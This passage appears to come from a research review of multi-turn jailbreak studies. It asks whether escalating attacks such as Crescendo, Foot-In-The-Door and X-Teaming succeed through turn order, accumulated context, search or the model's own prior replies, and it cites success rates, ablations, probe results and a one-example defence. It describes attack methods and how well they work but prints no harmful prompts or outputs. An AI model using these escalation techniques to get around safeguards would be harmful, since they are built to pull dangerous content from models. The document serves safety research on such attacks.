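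Another explanation for the result is that levels 9 to 11 are more harmful than levels 1 to 3. A history made of late levels resembles a short many-shot prompt on the target's subject, and it should work better if the attack depends on accumulating harmful content. To test whether smooth escalation matters, Weng and colleagues would have had to shuffle levels 9 to 11 before the final request. The success of the shortened version also shows that the attack can work without its gentle early levels, at least once someone has found the later requests. X-Teaming's successful conversations likewise needed only about half of their messages.

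Weng and colleagues also varied the number of levels. Success rose up to about 9 to 12 levels and then flattened. But adding levels adds turns as well as making the steps smaller, so either hypothesis could explain the rise.

They also found that the average harmfulness of the replies rose from 2.32 at the first level to 4.23 at the twelfth, and they take this as a sign that the model's alignment weakens during the conversation. But the requests become more harmful too, so a model whose willingness never changed would also give more harmful replies, as long as it kept answering. Asking each level's question in a new conversation would have shown how much of the rise was due to the conversation history.

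Weng and colleagues' transfer tests are more informative about search. They saved the histories of attacks on one model and presented them to other models. Histories from Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on 76% of requests against Mistral-7B and 70% against GPT-4o-mini. Histories from GPT-4o-mini succeeded on 85% against Mistral-7B and 64% against Qwen1.5-7B. A saved history can't adapt to its new target, so the attack kept most of its effectiveness without any search on that target, although the attacker had already searched on the original model.

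### Rising, repeated and random order

Li and colleagues' second experiment comes closest to testing order directly. It used an attack called MRCJ, which sends the target model a series of prepared questions before the real request. The questions come from a dataset that labels each one by its level of malice. The target model writes its own answers, so the source of the assistant turns stays the same throughout.

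The experiment used 50 final requests from AdvBench and arranged the questions before them in three ways, each with the same number of turns. In the rising order, each question was more malicious than the last. In the repeated order, the attacker reused low-malice questions throughout. In the random order, the questions covered the same range of malice as in the rising order, but were shuffled.

The competing views make different predictions about these arrangements:

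| View | Rising against repeated low | Rising against random |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulation, counting turns | Equal | Equal |
| Accumulation, counting harmful content | Rising does better | Equal |
| Organization | Rising does better | Rising does better |

Only the comparison with random order can separate organization from the accumulation of harmful content. These were the success rates:

| Target model | Rising | Repeated low | Random |
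|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna-13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama-3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

The results in Li and colleagues follow several different patterns across models. They report that rising order did best on every model, but on some it only tied for best.

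The Llama-3 results are the strongest evidence that order matters. Harmful questions in random order did no better than harmless repetition, but the same range of questions in escalating order did far better than either. The lead over random order was 34 points across 50 requests, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 17 to 51 points.

The results for Gemma-2 look more like an effect of accumulating harmful content. Rising and random order performed similarly, and both beat repetition. But the six-point difference between rising and random order amounts to three requests, and even the 24-point lead over repetition has an interval of about 5 to 43 points.

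Mistral and Qwen2 complied with nearly every request under every arrangement, so their results provide little evidence about the effect of order. On Qwen2, rising order succeeded on two more requests out of 50 than repetition did. ChatGLM tended to comply more often under rising order, but chance could easily produce differences of that size.

The Vicuna models fit none of the predictions. Repetition worked as well as escalation, but random order worked far worse. Order therefore mattered in some way, although the turns did not need to escalate.

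*MEEA* (2025), which describes another multi-turn attack, offers one possible explanation. It reports that repeated low-risk questions make a model more permissive, while highly toxic content early on keeps it strict for the rest of the conversation. Random order would often put a malicious question near the start, which the other two arrangements would never do.

The harmfulness scores make this explanation doubtful for Vicuna. On Vicuna-13B in random order, 28% of requests succeeded and the mean score was 3.48. A reply had to score at least 4 out of 5 to count as a success, so a failure could score at most 3. Even if every success scored 5, the failures must have averaged about 2.9, so nearly all of them scored 3. On Vicuna-7B the failures averaged at least 2.7. If the models had become strict, they would have refused and scored close to 1. On Llama-3, by the same arithmetic, the failures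 averaged no more than 1.8, so most of them probably were refusals. These estimates assume that the success rates and the mean scores describe the same replies. If they do, random order made Vicuna's answers less complete or less relevant, and the success rate fell sharply because a moderate drop in score put many replies just below the cut-off.

Even the result on Llama-3 may be due to recency rather than gradual escalation, since Li and colleagues did not test a shuffle that kept the most malicious question last.

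Rising and repeated order have identical mean scores, to two decimal places, on both Vicuna models and on Qwen2, as do rising and random order on Mistral. Four such matches would be very unlikely if the conversations were generated separately. Some conditions may have shared conversations, or there may be a reporting error.

### How much the results vary from run to run

A third experiment, on the same seven models, compared seven ways of pacing the escalation. Each had four steps, never decreased in malice and ended at the same level. An even pace did best on average, with a final success rate of 90%, against 71% to 85% for the others. But the best pace differed by model, and on some models final success varied widely with the pace, from 20% to 96% on Llama-3 and from 10% to 100% on Qwen2.

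This appears to be strong evidence that organization matters, since the number of steps and the end point were fixed. The number of tries doesn't explain the difference either, because on Llama-3 the most successful pace needed the fewest exchanges in total (130) and the least successful needed the most (625).

However, success rates in the same experiment varied widely even under identical conditions. All seven schedules begin with the same first step, but Mistral's success rate after that step was 80% in three of them, 38% in three and 54% in one. Two of the schedules also share their second step, and after it Llama-3's success rate was 42% in one and 10% in the other. Li and colleagues drew the preparatory questions at random, and results may depend heavily on which ones a run got.

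A gap of 32 points between two identical conditions is nearly as large as the 34- and 36-point advantages of rising order on Llama-3. The evenly rising order also appears in both experiments, apparently under the same conditions, yet its success rates were 82% and 68% on Llama-3 and 74% and 96% on ChatGLM. Li and colleagues give no error bars. The confidence intervals above allow for chance differences among the 50 requests but not for the draw of questions, so they are too narrow. Measuring the effect of order properly would require many draws of questions for each arrangement.

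Vicuna-7B complied with at least 98% of requests after one step, and Vicuna-13B with at least 84%, so escalation had little room to increase compliance.

The same thing can happen in other attacks that allow several turns. *PsychJail* (2026) reports on a persuasion attack of up to five turns, trained with a reward for early success. On Gemma-2-9B, it succeeded on 64% of requests in the first turn, 80% within two and 81% within three. Across four target models, the median successful attack took a single turn. Reporting only the success rate "within five turns" would imply longer persuasion than most successful attacks involved. The same caution applies to Li and colleagues' first experiment, which counted a success if any reply within ten turns reached the threshold.

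### Fixed plans, adaptive plans and agents

The remaining experiments test which parts of an organized attack contribute to its success. In one, Li and colleagues ran three versions of X-Teaming on 100 JailbreakBench requests, all with seven turns and the same number of retries. The fixed version followed a single plan to the end. The adaptive version chose from a pool of plans using numerical scores of the target's replies. In the agent version, a language model read the whole conversation and decided what to do next.

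| Target model | Fixed | Adaptive | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77% | 81% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 64% | 82% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 47% | 60% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 27% | 34% | 47% |

Success rose at every step on every model. Most of the gains from fixed to adaptive are small enough to be chance on any single model, but chance is less likely to produce gains on all four. Li and colleagues acknowledge that each step changes several things at once. The fixed version had one plan to try and the others had many, so the adaptive versions could also search more widely, even with the same number of turns and retries.

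The fixed version is perhaps the most useful for studying escalation. Three of these models also appear in the first experiment, which used the same requests and judge. Compared with the direct request in that experiment, a fixed plan raised success by 34 to 42 points, and the agent added another 21 to 28. So an attack can get more than half of its advantage without adapting its strategy to the target. That counts against adaptive search as the main explanation, though the fixed version still allowed retries and gave the judge several replies to score. This result doesn't distinguish accumulation from organization, because a fixed plan both builds up context and arranges it.

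*X-Teaming* (2025) instead varied the number of turns. Success rose from 19.5% with two turns to 92.7% with eight, then fell to 87.8% with ten. The paper suggests that the decline occurred because longer conversations dilute the context. But these percentages match 8, 38 and 36 successes out of 41, so if there were 41 requests, the decline is only two requests. The large rise is real, but like the gain from extra levels in Foot-In-The-Door, it fits both hypotheses.

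Li and colleagues also tested components of ActorAttack, which approaches a harmful request through several lines of questions. Using 400 HarmBench requests and three models, they increased the number of lines from one to five. Success rose and then began to level off. They suggest that extra lines mainly improve the chance of finding one that works, which is a search effect. Removing the chains of reasoning that lead each line towards its goal weakened the attack more. They take this as evidence that the chains make the final request look like the natural end of a legitimate discussion. But the chains also supply relevant content, and the test doesn't separate the effect of that content from the effect of its order.

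### How far the conclusion reaches

In their abstract, Li and colleagues claim that success depends more on how an attacker organizes the turns than on matched increases in context length or number of queries. Their claim in the body of the paper is weaker: the results are consistent with organization contributing something beyond the volume of context. The evidence supports the weaker claim. Their first experiment did not match the content of the contexts, and probably not their length. In the second, rising order clearly beat both alternatives on only one of seven models.

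They also did not include many-shot prompts, so the size of the order effect is hard to judge. On Llama-3, going from 46% to 82% multiplies the odds of compliance by about five. Matching that increase might take a few extra fabricated examples or a great many, depending on how steep Llama-3's many-shot curve is. If they had also tested the same 50 requests after various numbers of fabricated pairs, they could have expressed the advantage of rising order as an equivalent number of shots.

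The seven models in the order experiment are all open models from 2023 and 2024, and several barely resisted. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 3.1 Flash appear only in the experiments that don't vary order. Developers have since trained models to resist multi-turn attacks, so a newer model might detect an escalating series, or it might be just as vulnerable to it.

Other studies give indirect evidence at best. *Not All Turns Matter* compared successful and failed five-turn attacks on Qwen2.5-7B and found that successful ones typically begin with safe requests and become harmful later. The paper concludes that the effect of a request depends on when it comes. But this comparison doesn't show what would happen if the same requests came in a different order, because attacks that open with harmful requests may also be clumsier in other ways.

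Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Boiling the Frog*, tested newer models as office agents that edit files. The scenarios start with harmless edits, and any risky request comes later, at a position the researchers chose. Across nine models, the agents left a file in an unsafe state in 44% of cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so least often (20.5%) and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite most often (92.9%). The benchmark includes scenarios with zero, one or two risky requests, but it never reorders the requests within a scenario, so it can't show whether the harmless start made the agents more willing to carry out risky requests.

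## Whether it matters that the model wrote the earlier turns

The target model wrote its own replies under every arrangement in Li and colleagues' order experiment, so the results can't show whether it matters who wrote the replies. If a model gives more weight to replies it wrote than to forged ones, that alone could let an escalation beat the many-shot curve.

### The claim from psychology

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) state this idea most fully in *Foot In The Door*. Their attack is separate from the one of the same name by Weng and colleagues. They start from cognitive dissonance, the tension people feel when their attitudes and actions conflict. According to self-perception theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem set out in 1967, people also form attitudes partly by interpreting their own behaviour. Someone who agrees to a small request comes to see themselves as cooperative. Refusing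 a larger request would conflict with that self-image, so they tend to agree again.

Wang and colleagues argue that a language model faces a similar conflict between helping the user and following its safety rules, and that earlier agreement makes it more likely to help. Russinovich and colleagues suggest a less psychological explanation for Crescendo, that the attack works once the model has generated enough related content to override its safety training, helped by the model's tendency to attend to its own recent text.

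Wang and colleagues' attack breaks a refused question into smaller ones, and breaks those up again if necessary. It succeeded on 84% of 60 harmful questions on average across eight models, none of which answered more than 15% when asked directly. The test had no condition in which someone other than the model had written the agreeable replies, so it doesn't show that self-perception is the reason the attack works. The attack may also work because the smaller questions add relevant content to the context, or because splitting a refused question gives the attacker another try.

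If the theory were right, agreeing to a small request should help even when the agreement adds nothing useful to the context. But in Jordan's experiment with borderline opinions, answering a neutral question first made models less likely to grant the next request, though this may not hold for dangerous requests. Many-shot jailbreaking also works with agreement the target never gave, so the target's own agreement can't be necessary, though it might still help.

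### Removing turns from a Crescendo conversation

Russinovich and colleagues tested their explanation on Llama-2 70B, an open model whose token probabilities are available. They chose the mild task of getting the model to write a paragraph containing a particular swear word. The first request introduced the subject of swearing, the second narrowed it to the word, and the third asked for the paragraph but referred to the word only as "it". The model's refusals usually began with "I" and its compliant replies with "Sure", so the researchers used the probabilities of these two openings to estimate compliance.

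| Requests in the conversation | Estimated compliance with the last request |
|---|---|
| Second only | 36.2% |
| First and second | 99.99% |
| Second and third | 17.3% |
| All three | 99.9% |
| First, second, and a version of the third that names the word | Under 1% |

The first exchange greatly increased compliance, adding about 9.8 to the log odds for the second request and about 8.5 for the third. From the number of harmful examples alone, we would expect almost no effect, because the first request was harmless.

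The experiment doesn't show that authorship mattered, though, because removing the first exchange removes the user's message, the model's reply and the information in that reply together. When only the second and third requests remained, the model still wrote a reply about the word, but it usually refused to go further.

Russinovich and colleagues take the last row as evidence that using the model's own output works better than stating the task explicitly. But the last two rows have the same two exchanges before the final request, so who wrote those exchanges can't explain why the results differ. The rows differ in whether the user's message named the word. Referring to the word indirectly helped the request avoid a refusal, perhaps because the message no longer contained anything objectionable.

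That row also fits poorly with the foot-in-the-door explanation. In the psychological version, the person knows what the larger request is and agrees to it because they agreed to the smaller one. Llama-2 had already complied twice but still almost always refused the explicit request. Russinovich and colleagues don't report how often the model granted that request without the earlier turns, so those turns may have helped a little.

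They also cut the model's last reply before the final request down to its first sentence, then restored the rest one sentence at a time. Estimated compliance rose as the reply grew, except when a sentence acknowledged that the word was controversial. No single sentence was essential, since compliance still reached 100% without the most influential one. These results are consistent with compliance rising as relevant content accumulates, though some sentences reduce it.

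In a simpler test, the researchers added increasingly angry sentences before a friendly one and measured the probability that the model would continue with a swear word. The probability rose with each addition. The researchers had supplied the sentences, so context can have this kind of effect even when the model didn't write it. All these results come from one model and one kind of task. Also, a model that begins its reply with "Sure" doesn't always go on to comply.

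Wei and colleagues' turn-removal tests cover many more attacks. More than half of the two-turn attacks worked with the final message alone, so in those cases the model had no earlier reply to be consistent with. The shortened versions of longer attacks worked with new replies from the target, so they didn't depend on the exact replies it gave the first time, but the target still wrote the new replies itself.

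### Forged replies and claims of authorship

An escalation can also work when the target model didn't write the earlier replies. Weng and colleagues saved attack histories from one model and gave them to another, and the histories still worked for most requests. *GRAF* (2025) describes a multi-turn attack that fabricates parts of the dialogue history and outperforms the multi-turn attacks its developers compared it with. But neither result shows whether the target's own replies would have worked better than forged replies with the same content.

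Experiments outside jailbreaking have tested whether telling a model that it wrote something affects its answers. *Who Flips?* (2026) gave seven models arguments against their answers, either anonymously or with the claim that the model had produced the argument itself in an earlier session. Every model changed its answer more often when told the argument was its own, by 7.1 percentage points on average. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) reports a similar effect on moral dilemmas. Models committed to a position far more often when the prompt described it as their own earlier judgement, and the effect came from the word "your". It was large in older models and weaker in the newer one.

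These effects depend on the prompt labelling earlier replies as the assistant's, whether or not the model wrote them. The forged replies in a many-shot prompt carry that label too, so if it makes a model more likely to continue in the same way, it should strengthen both attacks, not just escalation. The label may not matter much to the many-shot attack, which still worked when Anil and colleagues swapped the user and assistant labels.

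That leaves wording as the main way real authorship could give escalation an advantage. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that models trained as assistants recognise and react to their own text. In one experiment, the researchers told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct there was a 50% chance they had written the start of its reply, then asked it to look for signs that they had. However, *Who Flips?* cites evidence that models struggle to recognise their own outputs. Even a model that recognised its own style might be no more willing to comply with a harmful request.

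### Internal activity during an escalation

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) examined how a model's own replies affect its internal activity during Crescendo. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version that other researchers had hardened with circuit breakers, a kind of fine-tuning that disrupts a model's activity when it begins to produce harmful text. Circuit breakers had cut the average success rate of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to 3.8%. Automated Crescendo still succeeded in 54% of attempts on the hardened model, compared with 64% on the original.

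Bullwinkel and colleagues carried out five successful attacks by hand for closer study, because the verdicts of automated judges didn't always match their definition of success. They also trained probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether a token belongs to harmful or harmless text. They trained the probes on 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless single exchanges. The probes correctly classified more than 99% of the tokens held back from training.

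They then kept each conversation's final harmful reply fixed, varied how many of the most recent turns the model received, and measured the share of the reply's tokens that the probe classified as harmful. The share tended to fall as they included more turns, usually most sharply when they added the second-to-last exchange. The final request often referred back to that exchange, so part of the drop may have come from the request starting to make sense. When they replaced the whole conversation with a direct request for the same material, the share was consistently much higher.

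Two more tests concerned the model's own earlier replies:

- **One user message.** The researchers put the entire history, replies included, into a single message from the user. The probe results hardly changed, and four of the five attacks still worked. The model refused the fifth.
- **Masked replies.** They prevented the model from attending to its earlier replies but left the user's messages visible. In some conversations, the probe then classified more of the final reply as harmful. In others, masking made much less difference.

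The first test suggests that these models gave no special weight to text labelled as the assistant's. It couldn't show whether the wording mattered, because it kept every word of the replies. The second test removed the wording and the information together, so even where masking mattered, another author's reply with the same information might have worked as well. The original Llama model seems to have been given another model's replies throughout, since the researchers had conducted the conversations with the hardened version.

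The evidence is also thin. Four successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate from about 28% to 99%. All the conversations came from successful Crescendo attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained the probes only on single exchanges, and they acknowledge that the probes may respond to some difference other than harmfulness. The probes' high accuracy may be misleading, because the researchers appear to have split the data by token, which would put parts of the same reply in both the training and the test set. The probes also classified replies that already existed, so their results don't show how likely the model was to write those replies.

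### Turning conversations into single prompts

In their M2S study, *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test of the effect of removing the conversation. They took 537 successful jailbreak conversations by human attackers, discarded the model's replies, and combined each conversation's user messages into a single prompt, in three formats.

| Target model | Original conversation | Range across the three formats | Best of the three for each conversation |
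|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2–85.8% | 89.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 67.0% | 59.2–63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 80.1% | 86.8–88.8% | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.5% | 83.2–88.6% | 95.5% |

The study's largest gain, on GPT-4o, compares one conversation with the best of three prompts, so it includes the effect of two extra tries. Taken separately, the formats raised the success rate in six of 12 comparisons and lowered it in the other six, for an average gain of about two points. Replies with the maximum harmfulness score became less common in ten of the 12 comparisons, so some of the new successes were probably less severe.

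The attacks kept most of their effectiveness without separate turns or live feedback, although every format did worse than the original on Llama-3-70B. The human attackers had already adapted their messages to a model when they wrote them, so these results don't show that they could have found the attacks without adapting.

M2S also does not show that the model's own text was unnecessary. It merges the turns into a single prompt that asks the model to answer the questions in order. By the time the model reaches the last question, it has already written answers to the others in the same reply and can still build on them.

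Ha and colleagues also found that the original conversations averaged about 2,700 tokens, including the model's replies. That is near the bottom of the 2,500 to 10,000 tokens estimated earlier for ten turns. The single prompts averaged about 1,100 tokens, but that figure leaves out the answers the model writes before reaching the last question, so these averages are not evidence that the attacks work equally well with less than half the context.

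### Hidden harm or overridden refusal

An escalation and a many-shot prompt might lead to compliance in different ways. An escalation could make the final request look harmless to the model, while a many-shot prompt could leave the harm obvious but override the refusal. If so, the many-shot curve would still be a useful measure of how large an escalation's effect was. But we would have less reason to expect an escalation to follow the curve, so a gap between them would be weaker evidence that order or authorship has an effect beyond that of accumulated context.

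Models seem to represent harmfulness and refusal separately. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied three small open models in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. At the last token of a user's request, the models' activity mainly reflected whether the request was harmful. A few tokens later, after the markers that end the user's turn, it mainly reflected whether the model would refuse.

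The researchers then calculated a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction, each from the average difference in activity between two groups of requests. Adding the harmfulness direction to the activity for a harmless request made the models more likely to judge it harmful. Adding the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without changing that judgement. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left most of the harmfulness signal in place.

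Other jailbreaks work differently. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *HARC* that a role-play attack on Llama-3.1-8B suppressed the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal, while PAIR's rewritten requests did the reverse. An attack that disguised requests as computer code suppressed both. The harmfulness signal returned once the model began its reply, though less strongly for the code attack. Neither this analysis nor the one by Zhao and colleagues included many-shot prompts or Crescendo, but the variety among the attacks they did include makes it plausible that those two also differ.

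Bullwinkel and colleagues' results fit the idea that escalation hides harm. By the end of a Crescendo conversation, their probes placed even the harmful reply closer to harmless text. In the attacks Chua and colleagues studied, by contrast, the harmfulness signal returned as the model wrote. But the two studies used different probes, so the attacks may not really differ in this way.

Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that multi-turn attacks don't succeed by hiding harmfulness. They ran Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming against three small open models and measured how well the models' activity at the end of a user's message distinguished attacks from harmless conversations. Harmful conversations became easier to distinguish as the attacks progressed. They were easiest to distinguish with the full conversation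 in the context, and generally harder when the researchers removed the history or merged it into one message.

Both findings could be correct. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their probes to detect harm in single exchanges, whereas Husieva and Alvarez got their clearest results with a direction calculated from multi-turn attacks. An escalation might produce a recognisable pattern of activity that differs from the one for an openly harmful request. A model whose safety training used mostly single requests could then fail to refuse, even though its activity contained enough information to identify the attack.

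Husieva and Alvarez's result could have less interesting explanations. As they point out, later messages tend to be more explicit, which would make harm easier to detect even if the conversation had no other effect. Their direction might also reflect the attacking model's writing style. The analysis is correlational, so it can't show that either signal caused the model to comply.

The evidence on many-shot prompts is no clearer. Chen and colleagues observed a shift towards harmless-looking activity, but they measured it against harmful requests that a model normally refuses and harmless ones that it normally answers. The shift could therefore reflect a weaker harmfulness signal, a weaker refusal signal or both. Measuring Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness and refusal directions separately, for both attacks on the same model, would be a better test.

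### One safe example against both attacks

Chen and colleagues explain the movement as a temporary form of fine-tuning. In their account, reading harmful examples changes a model's activity in roughly the way that a small training step on the same examples would. Their approximation has the form

change in activity ≈ −(η / N) × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)

where N is the number of examples, η is the size of the training step and each g is the effect of one example. Because the formula divides by N, it gives an average. If the examples have similar effects, adding more of them barely changes the result, so the formula as written doesn't explain why the attack grows stronger with more shots.

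The idea did lead to an effective defence. Chen and colleagues add one harmful question and a refusal after the user's real request. The table shows the attacks' success rates on HarmBench, with 32 examples in the many-shot prompt.

| Target model | Many-shot | Many-shot with defence | Crescendo | Crescendo with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 4.2% | 77.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 3.5% | 48.8% | 0% |
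| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% | 46.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% | 57.0% | 0% |

On a test of harmless requests that can look harmful, the defence raised Llama's refusal rate only from 9.0% to 9.2%, so it did not simply make the model refuse everything. But it worked well only when the added safe example came last. At the start of the context, the example reduced the many-shot attack's success rate on Llama only to 58.0%, and in the middle only to 42.5%. The pattern was the same for Crescendo. Counting safe and harmful examples would not predict this, because the count is the same wherever the safe example is placed.

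The same defence stops both attacks, but that doesn't show they use the same mechanism, because a refusal just before the reply might restore refusals whatever had weakened them. The exact numbers also warrant some caution. The success rates of Crescendo and X-Teaming both fell to exactly 0% on every model and both benchmarks, which is unusually uniform. The paper also gives 39.5% as Qwen's many-shot success rate at both 32 and 256 examples.

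The results without the defence offer better evidence of a difference. Crescendo did only moderately better than the many-shot prompt on the two small open models, but it succeeded about five times as often on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Adding examples might not have closed the gap, since even with 256 examples the many-shot attack reached only 10.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3. These models may have learned to resist openly harmful examples but not escalation. Crescendo also had more attempts, which could account for part of its lead.

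If a developer has trained a newer model specifically to resist long lists of harmful examples, the many-shot baseline will be low, and an escalation can easily beat it even if neither the order of the turns nor the target's authorship of the earlier replies contributes anything. A better control for such a model would be to take the escalation's own turns, make each one self-contained, shuffle them, and replace the target's replies with another model's wording.

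## Whether shifts persist in conversations without an attack

If escalation works like a ratchet, the shift should last beyond the turns that caused it and be hard to reverse. Attackers usually stop once they succeed, so most evidence on what happens afterwards comes from ordinary conversations about personal problems, office decisions or programming.

### What should happen after a shift

In the evidence-weighing account, each turn adds its weight to the log odds of compliance. A neutral turn has a weight near zero, so it barely changes the log odds. A turn with opposing evidence, such as a refusal, has a negative weight and cancels part of the shift. Plain accumulation therefore predicts that a shift will persist through neutral conversation but that opposing context will reduce it.

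Real models may also give less weight to older text. If so, a shift fades even during neutral conversation. If a turn loses 10% of its remaining weight with every later turn, more than half is left after six turns, so slow fading alone doesn't prove a ratchet. Better evidence would be that opposing turns move the model back less than equally strong turns moved it forward.

Suppose the log odds start at −4, an attack adds 6, and six opposing turns follow. Each of these turns subtracts 1 from the log odds in an ordinary model, but only 0.25 in one with a ratchet.

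| Account | Chance of compliance after six neutral turns | After six opposing turns |
|---|---|---|
| Plain accumulation | 88% | 2% |
| Accumulation with 10% fading per turn | 31% | 0.4% |
| Ratchet | 88% | 62% |

Neutral turns can't distinguish plain accumulation from a ratchet, because the shift persists in both cases.

It is hard to know whether two turns are equally strong, though. Suppose the normal assistant gives a harmful reply 2.5% of the time and a malicious character does so 50% of the time. One harmful reply then adds 3.0 to the log odds of the malicious character, while one harmless reply subtracts only 0.67, so it takes four or five harmless replies to cancel a harmful one. The Waluigi argument relies on this asymmetry. An experimenter would have to measure how much each turn moves the model, not just count the turns in each direction.

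### Personal disclosures

*Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested persistence with simulated users who revealed personal information at four levels, from public facts to emotional vulnerability. The target models were Qwen3-32B, Phi-4, Gemma-3-27B and GPT-5.6 Sol. Three language models judged the replies on 26 measures, including empathy, agreement and readiness to accept the user's view of a problem.

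In the main test, the user moved from the shallowest level to the deepest over seven turns, then made four shallow remarks. A comparison user stayed at the shallowest level throughout. At the seventh turn, 38 of the 104 combinations of model and measure differed between the two conversations. Four turns later, 30 of those differences were still detectable, but the median difference had shrunk to 58% of its original size. The estimated share remaining ranged from 38% on Phi-4 to 78% on Qwen3-32B.

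Simple dilution would produce a similar figure. If the effect depended on the average depth of the disclosures so far, adding four shallow turns would reduce it to 7/11 of its size, or 64%, because the same total would be spread over eleven turns instead of seven. Kwok and colleagues didn't test this formula, and gradual fading could fit equally well, but neither explanation requires a ratchet.

The order of the disclosures hardly mattered. Rearranging the rising sequence, with its last two disclosures left in place, changed only 5 of 416 comparisons. In the jailbreak experiment by Li and colleagues, by contrast, rising order had a large advantage on Llama-3. Varying the depth and duration of the disclosures together changed 85 of 416 comparisons, but this test covered a much wider range of histories than the reordering test, so the two aren't evenly matched. It also can't separate the effects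 of depth and duration from the effect of recency.

Some of the persistence may just be the model making sensible use of what the user said earlier. In one conversation, the user told GPT-5.6 Sol about having panic attacks while working on a project. Several shallow turns later, when the user needed to find a document, the model advised stopping if the search set off another panic attack. Its advice would have been worse if it had not taken the earlier disclosure into account.

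The target models wrote their own replies in every condition, so the study can't show whether fabricated replies would have had the same effect. It also didn't measure whether the models would answer a harmful request. The results show that a model's manner can stay altered for a few turns, but a lapse in refusals might fade faster or more slowly.

### Neutral, deleted and opposing turns

*Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning* (Chen, 2026) came closer to separating persistence from resistance to reversal. Chen scored whether a model encouraged users to turn to other people or presented itself as their only support. One of these stances was first set with a system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed before the conversation. Chen then switched to a generic prompt and continued with neutral turns.

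On small open models, including Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B, the two stances stayed about 60 points apart on a 100-point scale. Chen then added turns that disturbed a stance. The model barely recovered while those turns stayed in the context, but deleting them restored the earlier level. Shuffling the turns that had established a stance made little difference, and the effect stopped growing after about six turns.

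Chen calls this persistence a "lock-in", but simple accumulation, in which each turn adds to a running sum, predicts most of it. Neutral turns and shuffling leave the sum unchanged, and deleting a turn removes that turn's contribution. Shifts toward both stances persisted, whereas a ratchet should hold mainly in one direction. The stance that encouraged dependence did keep more of its initial shift (90–96%, against 63–77% for the opposite stance). This could indicate asymmetry, but the later turns were neutral, so it doesn't show that one stance was harder to reverse.

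A direct test would push a model's stance one way and then equally hard the other way. Chen reports that such a test in short conversations found no lasting gap, but the paper's limitations section says the study never ran the downward half. The study also didn't compare the models' own replies with fabricated ones or measure refusals of dangerous requests.

Evidence from much longer conversations suggests that a little opposing text can counteract a shift. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models on long programming sessions and found that some drifted substantially from their usual assistant manner. Condensing the session into a shorter record did not reliably remove the drift, but inserting a single exchange of about 78 tokens moved every model back towards its usual manner. Similarly, one safe example at the end of a many-shot prompt restores most refusals. The models' recovery would be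 surprising if drift could only increase.

Those sessions came from transcripts that the tested models had not written, so a model can drift even when it did not write the conversation history. Drift that comes from a model's own replies might still be harder to reverse, but the benchmark did not test this for all 23 models.

### A pattern that hardly needed the conversation

Before asking whether a shift persists, a researcher has to show that the conversation caused it. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2026) interviewed consumer versions of ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, often treating them as therapy clients. They counted recurring themes in the answers, such as shame, fear of replacement and descriptions of training as punishment.

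In 200 sessions, researchers either kept the whole conversation in the context or asked each question in a new chat. The sessions without history kept 96.4% of the overall score for these themes, so the conversation did not create the pattern. But the conversation did amplify the pattern, since the number of themes per answer rose by 0.044 with each question when the history was kept and fell by 0.037 when it was not.

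However, the new chats kept some of the earlier influence, because each one repeated the instruction that assigned the model its role. The first answers averaged 2.33 themes in both conditions, which Khadangi and colleagues treat as evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on history. The themes were present from the start, but the match between conditions adds no further evidence, since neither condition has any history at the first question.

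On one late question, sessions without history produced only 75.2% as many themes as those with history. That figure probably exaggerates the effect of history, because the question asked which themes kept recurring in the earlier conversation, and the sessions without history had no earlier conversation.

Another 100 sessions tested whether the shift could be reversed. After five questions, the interviewer continued as before, summarized the conversation, told the model to answer as if it had no access to the earlier turns, or corrected it by saying that its history involved no shame, fear or punishment. The correction produced no detectable reduction in the themes, but the estimate is imprecise because each condition had only 25 sessions. Telling the model to answer without the earlier turns lowered the number of themes by 0.67 per answer, with the largest drop on Gemini. Total session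 scores were not clearly lower than those of uninterrupted sessions.

New chats produced almost the same pattern, so there was little conversational shift for the correction to reverse, and its failure may not show resistance to opposing evidence. The correction also mentioned shame and punishment, which may have prompted the model to discuss them again. A better test would correct the model without naming those themes.

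These experiments measured how models described themselves, not whether they answered dangerous requests, although the paper's subtitle refers to "psychometric jailbreaks". They also included no fabricated conversation history. Their main lesson for research on escalation is that experimenters should use controls to measure what the opening instruction and the final request do on their own before attributing an effect to the turns between them.

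### When the user changes direction

Conversation history made little difference to the total score in the therapy interviews, but it made a large difference to some models in an experiment in *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026). Each model discussed a personnel decision for ten rounds with a simulated executive who had removed a senior employee. The executive then asked for a message that went against the direction of the conversation, either offering to reinstate the employee or permanently closing the role.

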